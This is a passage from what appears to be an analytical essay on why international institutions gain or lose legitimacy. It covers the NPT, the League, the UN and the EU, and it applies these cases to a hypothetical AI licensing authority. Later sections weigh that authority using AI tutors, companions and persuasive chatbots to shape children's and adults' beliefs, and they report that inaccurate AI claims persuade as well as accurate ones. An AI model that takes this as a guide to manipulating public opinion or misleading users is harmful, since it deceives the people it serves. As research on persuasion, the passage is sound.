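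Many states without nuclear weapons still resent the bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In 2008, the states that export nuclear technology agreed to trade with India, so a country that had refused the bargain received one of its main rewards. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, largely out of frustration at slow disarmament. No nuclear-armed state has joined the ban treaty, but its supporters did not leave the NPT in protest.

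This case is awkward for C2 because governments have upheld an order that many of them call unjust for over half a century. A defender of C2 could answer that most members give up little under the treaty because they never wanted nuclear weapons, or that governments now believe it is wrong to acquire them, whatever they think of the five states that have them. The record doesn't show which explanation is right. Either way, an institution can be visibly unfair for decades and keep its members if they think they would be less safe without it.

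### Bodies that cannot act

The League of Nations failed at the task it existed for after the Japanese army began to seize Manchuria from China, a fellow member, in September 1931. China appealed to the League. The League's Council asked Japan to withdraw, but its resolution needed a unanimous vote and Japan voted against it. A League commission took until October 1932 to report. In February 1933 the Assembly voted 42 to 1 to accept the commission's findings, which rejected Japan's case. The League imposed no sanctions, and Japan gave notice that it would leave the League but kept Manchuria.

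When Italy invaded Abyssinia (now Ethiopia) in October 1935, members of the League of Nations banned arms sales to Italy and restricted trade and loans within weeks. But they left out oil, and Britain and France, which still hoped for Italy's help against Germany, kept the Suez Canal open to Italian ships. In December the press revealed that the British and French foreign ministers had secretly agreed to offer Italy much of Abyssinia. Italian troops took the capital in May 1936, and the League lifted its sanctions that July.

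On 1 July 1936, seven smaller European states, including Sweden, the Netherlands and Switzerland, declared that they could not regard the duty to impose sanctions as binding while members applied the League's rules so inconsistently. They remained members but withdrew their promise to enforce the League's decisions, without which it could not protect anyone. Over the next three years, several Latin American states gave notice that they would leave. The League formally existed until 1946. Failure and unfairness were hard to separate in this case, because the League had failed partly by treating a great power's aggression more leniently than its rules required.

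The UN's founders tried to avoid the League's fate by giving the Security Council's five permanent members a veto. As a result, the Council often cannot act. Russia vetoed a draft resolution on its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and the United States has vetoed several calls for a ceasefire in Gaza. The drop in the UN's favourability between 2021 and 2024 coincided with both wars, although no survey shows that the vetoes caused it.

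However, the veto also gives great powers a reason to stay. Japan left the League after the League condemned it. Russia could block the Council's condemnation, and it had no need to leave when the General Assembly condemned it a few days later by 141 votes to 5, because Assembly resolutions on such matters do not bind states. Only Indonesia left the UN in its first 80 years, in 1965, and it returned within two years. The UN seems to have kept the strongest states as members by giving them a privilege that makes the institution less fair and less effective. Governments that dislike this arrangement have worked around it. For example, every veto since 2022 has led to a debate in the General Assembly.

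### Bodies that act and disappoint

An institution may also do its work and still fall short of what people expect. UN peacekeepers arrived in Mali in 2013 to protect civilians and support a peace agreement. During their mission, jihadist groups spread from the north into the centre and across the country's borders, and more than 300 peacekeepers died. Many Malians wanted the peacekeepers to fight the jihadists, which their mandate did not allow. In June 2023 Mali's foreign minister demanded that the mission leave without delay. The Security Council ended the mission's mandate two weeks later, because peacekeepers cannot operate for long without the host government's consent.

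Here too the government had other motives. A month earlier, UN investigators had reported that Malian soldiers and foreign fighters had killed at least 500 people in the town of Moura. The mission had failed, and its failure was useful to a government that wanted fewer witnesses. The same government later gave notice that it was leaving the ICC.

### When prevention works too well to see

A body that prevents disasters has the opposite problem, because people can't see its successes. Before the year 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that could not handle the new date. Little went wrong, and many people concluded that the danger had never been real. Countries that had prepared less also had few problems, so it is still hard to say how much damage the repairs prevented.

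In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared US federal spending on natural disasters with election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for spending on preparation, although each dollar of preparation saved about 15 dollars in later damage. The study covers one country and one kind of disaster, but any body whose work is mostly preparation would face the same incentive.

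The WHO has been accused of both overreacting and underreacting. In 2009 it declared a swine flu pandemic, and governments bought large stocks of vaccine. The disease proved milder than many had feared, and in 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused health authorities of causing unjustified fear. In 2014 the WHO waited until August to declare an international emergency over an Ebola outbreak that had been known since March, and critics condemned it for reacting too slowly. Swine flu was mild mainly by luck, so 2009 was closer to a false alarm than to a successful prevention, but most people have no way to tell the difference.

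Suppose a citizen thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that some danger is unreal, a 25 per cent chance that it is real and the responsible body prevents it, and a 25 per cent chance that it is real and the body is useless, in which case a disaster has a 5 per cent chance of happening each year. After 50 years without a disaster, the citizen should put the chance that the body is useless at about 2.5 per cent. The chance that the body works rises to about 32.5 per cent, but the chance that there was never any danger rises to 65 per cent. The ratio between these last two stays at two to one however long the quiet lasts, because quiet is equally likely in both cases. Only other evidence, such as near misses or disasters in places the body does not cover, can help the citizen tell whether the body works or the danger was never real.

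### What experiments show about procedure and performance

Historical cases mix unfairness, failure and self-interest. Survey experiments can separate at least the first two, because researchers decide what each person reads. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States in late 2016. They randomly assigned people to read either one favourable sentence about an organisation or nothing, then asked them to rate their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10. The sentences covered the IMF, the UN's work on military conflict, and the UN's work on climate change. Half described how the organisation works (procedure), and half described what it achieves (performance).

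| What people read about the organisation | Type | Rise in confidence (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Its actions strengthen democracy in affected countries | Performance | 0.53 |
| It responds on time | Procedure | 0.46 |
| It holds its meetings in public | Procedure | 0.43 |
| Its actions benefit everyone equally | Performance | 0.38 |
| Its actions are effective | Performance | 0.37 |
| All countries have an equal say | Procedure | 0.26 |

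All six effects are statistically significant. On average, the performance sentences raised confidence by 0.43 and the procedure sentences by 0.38, a difference too small to show which matters more. The gap also depends on how the qualities are classified. Dellmuth and colleagues count a timely response as procedure, but many readers would call it performance, and moving it would widen the gap to 0.43 against 0.34. They conclude that both matter and that reducing legitimacy to any single quality would be a mistake.

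Equal say had the smallest effect, even though governments have left organisations over it. Many respondents may not have believed the sentence about equal say, which is untrue of the IMF, where votes depend largely on the size of a country's economy. Or Americans and Germans may not want an equal say, since their countries now have more. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

The results also varied by organisation. For the IMF, every sentence except the one about equal say raised confidence. For the UN's security work, only the sentences about open meetings and democracy raised it, and for its climate work none did. Dellmuth and Tallberg's 2023 analysis adds four regional bodies, including the African Union and the EU, and finds overall effects between 0.24 and 0.42. The effects were strongest in the United States. No effect was significant for any single regional body,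 though each of those tests used respondents from only one country. People with more education and those who often discussed politics with friends responded no differently from others.

These shifts are small, roughly 2 to 5 points on a 100-point scale. Dellmuth and colleagues argue that the effects are probably larger in real life, because people meet the same information repeatedly and react more strongly to bad news than to good. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test repetition or bad news. It changed only what people heard about organisations, not how the organisations work, and a favourable sentence raised confidence whether or not it was accurate. The experiments therefore support C3 only where people find out about unfairness and failure. They also give some support to A1.

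An international body's power may matter less to the public than its critics assume. Anderson, Bernauer and Kachi (2017), in *Towards a More Nuanced Understanding of How International Pooling of Authority*, described different versions of a global climate regime to 1,600 people in Germany and 1,600 in the United States. States decided by consensus in some versions and by majority vote in others, and decisions took effect either automatically or only after national parliaments had ratified them. Respondents understood that the stronger versions took control away from their country, but on average they found them no less legitimate, and those most interested in international politics found them more legitimate. People who thought the regime would work well and had good procedures also tended to see it as more legitimate. But respondents had not yet lost anything under any of these versions,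 and they might react differently once a majority had outvoted their own government.

Many people may not judge international organisations individually. Dellmuth and Tallberg's 2025 review describes a study in which Koru and Mutz questioned the same Americans five times. The respondents held stable opinions of international organisations but rarely distinguished one organisation from another. In a related experiment, Republicans thought invented organisations were more liberal when the researchers called them international rather than national. People who do not distinguish between organisations may not notice when one improves its procedures, and they may blame it for another's failures.

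### Unfairness and failure in an AI authority

Judging from these cases, a body that licensed the most capable AI would probably begin with a division like the one in the NPT. A limit on new systems would protect the lead of American and Chinese companies much as the treaty's 1967 cut-off protected five nuclear powers.

Governments would be harder to persuade to accept the AI bargain, for two reasons. First, NPT negotiators could offer reactors as compensation for giving up bombs, even though the two technologies overlap. An AI model that helps to design medicines may also help to attack computer networks, so its benefits are harder to share without sharing the danger. Second, most governments want advanced AI for their economies and armies, whereas most NPT members never wanted a bomb. The self-interest that has held the NPT together would therefore be weaker, at least until governments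 feared each other's AI as much as they fear each other's nuclear weapons.

The authority would also have to decide whether to give the United States and China vetoes, a choice on which the League and the UN differed. If they had vetoes, it could not restrain the two states that matter most, and others would see it as their instrument. Without vetoes, either might refuse to join or might leave, as Japan left the League. The first government penalized would also have every reason to call enforcement selective. As with the ICC, others would believe this more readily if the early cases all came from one part of the world.

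The authority's main achievement would be preventing disasters, but any harm it did would be much easier to see. A company would know that the authority had refused it a licence, and patients might hear that the refusal had delayed a treatment, but nobody could point to the attack or accident that the refusal had prevented. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation, even a rational citizen would grow more confident over the decades that AI had never been dangerous. The authority could publish its near misses, but some would be too dangerous to describe in detail, and sceptics would suspect it of exaggerating to justify its powers.

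The history of nuclear weapons suggests that a body set up to prevent a danger can still persuade people it is needed when the danger has a famous example. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Sixty years later, nine did. Historians dispute how much credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty deserves, but few people conclude that nuclear weapons were never dangerous, because Hiroshima is so well known. An AI authority founded early enough to prevent the first catastrophe would have no such reminder, unlike one founded after a catastrophe.

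### Whether reform can restore support

An institution can also sometimes win back members by fixing what they complained about. The clearest case is UNESCO. The United States left in 1984 and the United Kingdom a year later, both complaining of poor management and political bias. They also objected to plans for a new world information order, which they saw as a threat to press freedom. Under Federico Mayor, who became director-general in 1987, UNESCO dropped those plans and overhauled its management. The United Kingdom rejoined in 1997. In September 2002, President George W. Bush told the UN that the United States would return too, because "This organization has been reformed".

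Bush had another motive, since he used the same speech to seek the UN's backing against Iraq. American support also did not last, because reform had answered one set of complaints without protecting UNESCO from later ones. The United States stopped paying in 2011, after UNESCO admitted Palestine as a member. It returned from a second absence in 2023, then announced in 2025 that it would leave for a third time at the end of 2026.

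It is less clear that reform wins back the public. The experiments imply that people who heard about better procedures at the IMF or the Security Council would gain a little confidence in those institutions. Stockholm University's *Can institutional reforms improve the legitimacy of international organizations* is pessimistic about reform doing the same for bodies that deal with climate change, because people's existing beliefs and cultural conflicts probably shape their attitudes to those bodies more than institutional qualities do. Reform might restore confidence in an AI authority at first, but be less effective once AI had become a matter of party loyalty.

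The states that could approve a reform are often the ones that gain from the unfairness. The UN Security Council grew from 11 to 15 members in 1965, which gave African and Asian states more seats, but the five permanent members kept their veto. Any one of them can also block an amendment to the UN Charter. The founders of an AI authority could avoid this problem by making its rules easier to change, but the leading AI states might then refuse to join.

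An authority can still lower its yearly risk through reform, without deceiving anyone, and C3 has to account for this even if AI persuasion fails. For an AI authority, though, correcting unfairness could also make it worse at its task. Giving poorer states access to the most capable systems would answer the charge that it hoards the benefits, but it would also create more places where the disaster it exists to prevent could begin.

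## How generational change alters support

An institution can treat its members fairly, do its job well and still lose support, if the people who remember why it exists die and their successors see no need for it. *The loss of European memory* (Verovšek, 2019) describes such a change in western Europe. People who had lived through two world wars as adults began European integration to prevent a third. Those who came of age during the second war deepened integration with open borders and the euro. Around 2000, leadership passed to people with no memory of the war. They remember the long postwar boom, and many credit it to independent nation states, although those states' economies were already integrating. Verovšek finds support for far-right populists concentrated in this group.

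Verovšek (2025), in *Collective Memory and the Stalling of European Integration*, uses the same argument to explain why the EU's leaders have stopped deepening integration since 2000. But he expects a younger, more pro-European group of leaders to take over, so even on his account, support can recover after the founders have gone.

### Cohort, age and period effects

If a survey finds that 25-year-olds trust an institution less than 75-year-olds do, the gap may be a cohort effect or an age effect. In a cohort effect, people born at about the same time (a cohort) keep the views they formed in their youth, and the two groups differ because they grew up in different circumstances. In an age effect, people learn to trust the institution as they get older, so today's 25-year-olds will catch up. A period effect, such as that of a war or a financial crisis, changes opinion at all ages at once. If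 the mix of ages stays the same, the deaths of older people change average support only where there is a cohort effect.

One survey cannot separate age from cohort, because everyone who is 25 in a given year belongs to the same cohort. Repeating the survey for decades helps but doesn't fully solve the problem, since age always equals the survey year minus the year of birth. Suppose each cohort's support stays flat as it ages, and people born in any year are half a point more supportive than those born the year before. Later cohorts may simply start out more favourable and never change. It is also possible that the cohorts do not differ at all, and that everyone's support falls by half a point a year with age while events raise it by the same amount. Both explanations predict the same numbers in every survey, but if the events stopped, overall support would keep rising under the first and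 stop rising under the second. Researchers have to add assumptions to choose between them, for example that ageing has no steady effect, and different assumptions can produce different answers.

### How replacement moves an average

Average support is the sum of each cohort's share of the adult population times that cohort's average support:

*S* = *w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*m*ₖ

Here *w* is a cohort's share and *m* is its average support. The overall average changes when people change their minds, which alters *m*, or when old cohorts die and new ones reach adulthood, which alters *w*. Cohort replacement is the part of the change that comes from *w* alone.

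If adult life lasts 60 years and there are equal numbers of people at every age, half of all adults are new after 30 years. If confidence in an institution is 60 per cent in every existing cohort and 40 per cent in every new one, overall confidence falls over those 30 years from 60 per cent to ½ × 60 + ½ × 40 = 50 per cent. This is a drop of a third of a percentage point a year, without anybody changing their mind. Trust in the EU fell by 22 points in the six years after 2007, so a single crisis can hide a trend this slow.

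In this example the decline also stops after 60 years, once every adult belongs to the new cohorts, and average confidence stays at 40 per cent. Replacement would keep lowering it by a third of a point a year only if each year's new adults were a third of a point less supportive than the previous year's. Forgetting is unlikely to produce that, because people born long after a war cannot remember it any less than their parents did. It explains a fall to a lower level better than an endless decline. The lower level could still matter for C3, since an institution with 40 per cent support can lose less of it before a crisis becomes fatal.

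### Young people and the UN

Someone who was 18 when the UN began in 1945 turned 93 in 2020, so by then nearly all the adults of the founding period had died. Yet 48 per cent of respondents in the surveys that Dellmuth and Tallberg combined still had confidence in the UN. Their series begins in 1994, so it cannot show how much support the UN had lost before then. But it shows that an international body can keep the confidence of about half the public after almost all of its first generation has died.

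Younger adults now often support the UN more than older adults do. Pew Research Center's *United Nations seen favorably by many across 25 countries* (2025) reports that people under 35 generally view it more favourably than people aged 50 and over. In Brazil, 68 per cent of the younger group and 44 per cent of the older group had a favourable view, although older Brazilians were also less likely to give an answer. The Global Observatory analysis of the World Values Survey and its European counterpart found that 18- to 29-year-olds were significantly more confident in the UN than older people in 70 per cent of the countries and territories covered. Africa was an exception. In Kenya, Nigeria, Zimbabwe, Egypt and Tunisia, which made up five of the eight African countries in the data, the oldest group (50 and above) had the most confidence.

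If the young kept these views for life, replacement would raise support for the UN in most countries. With a ten-point gap between arriving and departing cohorts, the formula gives a rise of about four points in 25 years. But in the 17 countries that Dellmuth and Tallberg could track from 1994 to 2019, confidence fell by 11 points. Perhaps people lose confidence in the UN as they age, or events lowered confidence at every age by more than replacement raised it. The age gap may also be newer than the decline. The surveys don't rule out any of these explanations, so young people's support today is weak evidence about opinion in 2050.

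In the United States, views of the UN depend less on age than on party, and the age gap runs in opposite directions in the two main parties. Pew Research Center found that 42 per cent of Republicans under 50 viewed the UN favourably, against 32 per cent of older Republicans. Among Democrats, 80 per cent of the older group did, against 74 per cent of the younger. Liking the UN is also different from wanting one's country to be active abroad. According to Pew's *Younger Americans are less likely than others to support an active role*, 39 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 29 thought it extremely or very important for the country to be active in world affairs, compared with 73 per cent of those aged 65 and over. A generation could therefore view an international body favourably and still not object if its government stopped funding it.

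### Memory of war and support for the EU

The EU is a better test because its regular survey, the Eurobarometer, has tracked opinion since the early 1970s. *Why are baby boomers the most Eurosceptic generation?* (Devine, 2019) uses British responses from 1970 to 2017 to compare generations, taking account of education, occupation and political outlook. People who came of age during the Second World War were more favourable to European integration than the two generations after them, as Verovšek's argument predicts. The gap was about the size Devine would expect from two fewer years of education. But millennials, who are furthest from the war, were the most favourable generation.

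Devine also tested whether memory of the war explained the gap. The Eurobarometer asks people what the EU means to them personally, and "peace" is one of the possible answers. When he controlled for this answer, the differences between generations shrank by about 20 per cent. Concern about borders and national identity accounted for almost 22 per cent of the differences, and doubts about how democratic the EU is for 45 per cent. These shares may overlap, so they should not be added up. Forgetting the war seems to explain a minor part of the gap. Devine suggests that the post-war generations were hostile partly because they grew up during the end of empire and the first mass immigration from the Commonwealth.

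Down and Wilson found a similar curve in a cross-national study, which Devine describes in the dissertation *Generational Effects and Support for the European Union in the UK* (2018). People who came of age between 1952 and 1971 were 5.9 per cent less likely to support the EU than those born after 1986, and there was some evidence that the war generation was more supportive than the one after it. Devine also warns that even detailed statistical models usually explain only 3 to 15 per cent of the variation in attitudes to integration, so a person's generation is a poor guide to what that person thinks.

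Evidence from across Europe mostly suggests that generational replacement has increased support for the EU. *Growing up in a globalized society* (2018) analyses about 1.5 million Eurobarometer responses from 1973 to 2015 and finds that older people were about twice as likely as younger people to oppose membership. Generation mattered much more than stage of life. People were more favourable if they had come of age after their country joined, and especially if they had grown up in the era of globalisation. EUobserver's *Feeling of 'Europeanness' on the rise, study says* reports a similar finding by Austrian sociologists, that older people attached only to their nation were dying out.

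Schröder, Braun and colleagues (2024), in *A matter of time, not generations*, disagree about the cause. They found that emotional attachment to the EU rose in every cohort between 1991 and 2023. They argue that there are no "generations of Europeans" and that attachment can grow faster than generations are replaced. According to dpa's *EU citizens increasingly attached to the Union, major study finds*, the data covered 600,000 people in 27 states, and the pandemic and the war in Ukraine strengthened attachment while the eurozone crisis weakened it. The two studies measured different things, opposition to membership and emotional attachment, and may also have separated age, period and cohort effects differently. Neither study supports the claim that the EU loses support as its founders die.

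New generations can still turn against an institution because of what happens to them while they are growing up. Gavresi finds in *The Legacy of Growing Up in a Recession* that people who have lived through several recessions trust European institutions less and are more likely to want to leave the EU. If such distrust lasts, a failure can keep reducing support for an institution long after the economy has recovered. Failure and generational change are separate causes in C3, but here generational change prolongs the effects of failure.

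### How institutions pass belief on

Beliefs can survive through memory, but institutions also use ritual to sustain them. Huyst (2014) writes in *Generation Europe* that European leaders meeting at Fontainebleau in 1984 discussed using symbols, myths and celebrations to strengthen Europe. Twenty years later, Luxembourg's Jean-Claude Juncker was still saying, "We must go back to teach Europeans to love Europe."

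Routine contact with an institution may build support better than ceremony does. Devine suggests that British millennials were favourable to the EU because membership was normal to them, which fits the finding about people who came of age after their country joined. People who had never known a world without an AI authority might also find it strange to abolish it. But millennials' support did not keep Britain in the EU. The most favourable generation was also the youngest, and older voters outnumbered it in the 2016 referendum. Routine can also keep people dependent on an institution without convincing them that it has a right to rule, as when someone uses the euro every day because there is no convenient alternative.

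Schools offer the most direct control over what a new generation hears, and the best evidence on their influence comes from China. Between 2004 and 2010, the government introduced a new high-school politics curriculum, openly intended to shape students' beliefs. Provinces adopted it in different years, so students in the same province who started high school a year apart could have entirely different politics textbooks. *Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University in 2013. It compared students who started high school in consecutive years within each province, then subtracted the difference between the same years in provinces where the curriculum had not changed. This removes permanent differences between provinces and any nationwide change from one year to the next.

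Students who had used the new books trusted government officials more and thought bribery less common. They rated China as more democratic but were more sceptical of unrestricted democracy and free markets, as the government had intended. These attitudes shifted by about 10 to 20 per cent of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary between people. Their trust in banks, foreign investors and people in general did not change, so the books had not simply made them more trusting. The books had no significant effect on national identity or political activity, and views on the environment moved slightly away from what the government wanted.

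The researchers also calculated persuasion rates, meaning the share of people who adopted a view because of the message, among those who would not otherwise have held it. The median rate across all the survey questions was 8 per cent, and more than a quarter of the questions had rates above 20 per cent. An earlier study of the American television channel Fox News found rates of 3 to 8 per cent.

These rates can be put into the replacement example, in which 60 per cent of departing cohorts and 40 per cent of arriving ones have confidence in an institution. Suppose it could teach every new cohort and persuade some of the 60 per cent who would otherwise lack confidence:

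| Persuasion rate in each new cohort | Confidence in new cohorts | Average after 30 years | Average after 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| 8% | 44.8% | 52.4% | 44.8% |
| 20% | 52% | 56% | 52% |
| 33.3% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

At the median rate measured for Chinese textbooks, schooling would recover about a quarter of the loss. To prevent the loss entirely, the institution would have to persuade a third of the doubters in every new cohort and keep their support for life. The estimate of a quarter assumes that the Chinese rate would also apply to an international body, which nobody has tested.

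The study has other limits. Only 18.6 per cent of Peking University's undergraduates responded. Students there had done very well at school, so they probably learned the material better than most, but Cantoni and colleagues say they have a reputation for being liberal and critical of the government, which could make them harder to persuade. Some may have hidden their real opinions, although 65 per cent rated their trust in local government at 3 or below on a five-point scale. The researchers questioned them within a few years of leaving school, so the results do not show what they will believe at 40. The study also compares one official curriculum with another, in a country whose government runs the schools and sets the exams. An international body would normally need national governments to teach on its behalf, including those whose consent it was in danger of losing.

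### When official schooling fails

Compulsory lessons can also backfire. Cantoni and colleagues cite Vasiliki Fouka's work on US states that tried to assimilate German-Americans by banning German from elementary schools after the First World War. Fouka found that the children affected were later less likely to volunteer to fight in the Second World War and more likely to marry within their own ethnic group.

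East Germany's attempt to teach loyalty to the state failed on a larger scale. Its schools taught Marxism-Leninism in compulsory civics lessons, and most teenagers joined the official youth organisation. In surveys by the state's own youth research institute in Leipzig, about half of apprentices identified strongly with the country in 1985, but fewer than one in five did by late 1988. This was a period effect, since the fall was much too fast for cohort replacement. The economy was stagnating, the Soviet Union was reforming while East Germany's leaders refused to, and most households could watch West German television. In 1989 many young adults who had known no other system left through Hungary or joined the protests.

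Communist schooling may still have had a lasting effect. Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln found that, after reunification, East Germans wanted the state to do more for people than West Germans did. The researchers could not separate the effect of schooling from that of the rest of life under communism, but their result suggests that a system can shape what people want from government even if it loses their loyalty.

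### AI in the upbringing of new cohorts

A textbook gives every pupil the same material, whereas an AI tutor could find out what a child doubts, answer that doubt and return to it a week later. An AI companion, a chatbot designed to act as a friend, could continue the conversation at home for years, with no teacher or parent listening. An AI authority might not even need to control the schools, since it would license the most capable models and could require developers to make them describe it favorably. These are inferences from what the technology can do and from the powers such an authority would have by definition.

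It is unclear how much this would add to ordinary schooling. The Chinese students knew the state had written their textbooks, and many moved towards its views anyway, so children might also accept a tutor they knew was biased. But if the same system taught children everywhere, one leaked instruction could discredit it with a whole generation. Parents and friends would still influence children, and the German-American case suggests that outside pressure can make families hold on to their identity more firmly.

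In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American organisation that studies children's use of technology, 72 per cent of US teenagers said they had tried an AI companion, which shows exposure but not influence. A child who was six when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 is nine or ten in October 2026, so no study can yet have followed children who grew up with conversational AI into adulthood. Experiments in which adults talk to a chatbot a few times are a poor substitute. A better test would copy the Chinese study. If regions introduced the same AI tutor in different years, researchers could compare how much pupils in neighbouring school years trust the body that controls it, and question the same people again ten years later.

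## What AI persuasion does to a person's opinions, and how long it lasts

A2 holds only if AI changes what people think and the change lasts. Researchers have tested both on tens of thousands of adults, mostly by having each person chat with a chatbot by text. One conversation shifts political opinions more than skilled human persuaders can, but most of the shift wears off within months.

### How an experiment works

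*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 paid volunteers held 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, volunteers first rated their agreement with a statement about UK policy from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigned them an AI persuader, a human persuader or, for comparison, a chatbot that talked about a neutral topic. Conversations with a persuader lasted a median of 14 minutes, and nobody told the volunteers whether their partner was human. Afterwards, they rated the statement again.

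Suppose average agreement rises from 40 to 55 among people who talked to an AI persuader, and from 40 to 42 among those who had the neutral chat. The effect of persuasion is 15 minus 2, or 13 percentage points (pp). The other 2 points would have appeared anyway, perhaps because people answer a question differently the second time. A 13-point effect on this scale could come from everyone moving a little or a few people moving a lot, so it does not mean that 13 people in 100 changed sides.

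### AI against skilled humans

The human persuaders were 132 ordinary volunteers, 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising company, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which policy statements everyone would argue for. They also did about eight hours of paid research, and they earned more if they were more persuasive. The best persuaders in each of the three skilled groups could win up to £1,000.

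| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary volunteers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI shifted opinions by about 13 points, and its lead over every group was statistically significant. The last row covers 43 debaters who returned and spent eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They then wrote longer messages with more facts, but the improvement in their results was too small to distinguish from chance. No individual human did better than AI's average. Among volunteers who at first opposed the statement, 48 per cent supported it after talking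 to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human.

AI seems to have become more persuasive than humans only recently. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that chatbots changed Americans' opinions about as much as a video of a teacher or ordinary campaign advertisements did. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that the seven newer models it tested were more persuasive than campaign advertisements.

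Under A4, the authority would have better AI than its critics. How much that would help depends on what makes a model persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 models in experiments with 76,977 people. On average, a model trained with ten times as much computing power was only 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points because the company had trained them differently after the initial, most expensive stage. Adding a second program that picked the most promising of at least 12 possible replies raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 to 9 points, which matched the older GPT-4o. Giving models personal information about the user added less than half a point on average.

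A bigger model would therefore give an authority only a modest advantage in persuasion, and critics could offset much of it with cheap models and clever training. But this evidence comes from models available by May 2025, and future systems may persuade people in ways these models could not.

### Speed and the number of claims

AI's advantage over the debaters came from how much it could write. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply, which averaged 54 words, while AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI to human speed and limited its messages to human length, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

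The limit also reduced the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. The relationship was logarithmic, so an increase from 10 claims to 20 was associated with about the same gain as an increase from 20 to 40. If the relationship is causal, an authority would gain less from each additional fact in a conversation.

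The experiment cannot isolate the effect of the claims, because slowing the AI changed the speed, length and content of its messages all at once. But the volunteers' ratings support the idea that the claims mattered, since the slower AI's ratings fell most for the strength of its arguments and for how much people felt they had learned. Hackenburg and colleagues' *Levers* study also found that instructions to provide facts and evidence worked best of eight approaches, producing a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Deep canvassing, in which a persuader builds rapport through patient, non-judgmental conversation, did worse than the plain instruction. Chen and colleagues partly based their 2025 chatbots on that technique, which may be one reason they found no advantage for AI.

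In the 2026 experiments, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and volunteers whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied. In the *Levers* study, the training and instructions that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (2026) found that AI systems presented as fact-checkers changed people's trust in news headlines even when their verdicts were wrong.

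An authority that had failed could therefore persuade people that it had succeeded, at least during a conversation. But it would make dozens of checkable claims to each of millions of people, and if many were false, they would give its critics a lot of evidence against it.

### Opinions and actions

Favourable opinions are of limited use to an authority unless they affect what people do, such as how they vote or whether they join a protest. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, had 14,779 UK adults talk to an AI, either about a neutral topic or about one of eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. Talking about the petition raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in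 one experiment and 19.7 in another.

The models and instructions that changed opinions most were no better than others at getting people to sign a petition. Providing facts was among the best ways of changing opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, while a strategy that combined all the techniques raised it by 23.7. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not already supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had. This suggests that an authority could more easily use AI to get sympathisers to speak up than to turn opponents into active supporters. However, signing a petition is quick and free, so the result is weak evidence about riskier actions.

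AI was also better than human canvassers at raising money. In the fourth experiment in Hackenburg and colleagues' study of expert persuaders, volunteers talked to AI or to one of 18 canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' company had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

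### How quickly the effect fades

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their volunteers again in September 2026, and 2,782 people rated the same statements a median of 10 months after their conversations about policy. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Volunteers from the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it the volunteers gave.

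The 1.9-point estimate is uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 3.3, about a third of the volunteers did not return, and the researchers registered a plan in advance for the main experiments but not for the follow-up. But the volunteers were probably not just saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, since such an effect would be unlikely to last for months.

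Changes to other beliefs seem to fade more slowly. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) report that in their 2024 experiments, people who had talked to an AI about a conspiracy theory still believed it less two months later. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested whether AI could make people more willing to admit that their beliefs might be wrong, and measured the result again after two weeks.

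| Study | What AI tried to change | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| *General Intellectual Humility* | Intellectual humility | 2 weeks | All |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, *Levers* | Opinions on UK policy | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Opinions on immigration policy | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Costello and colleagues, on their 2024 experiments | Belief in a conspiracy theory | 2 months | Nearly all |
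| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Donations to charity | 4.5 months | None detectable |
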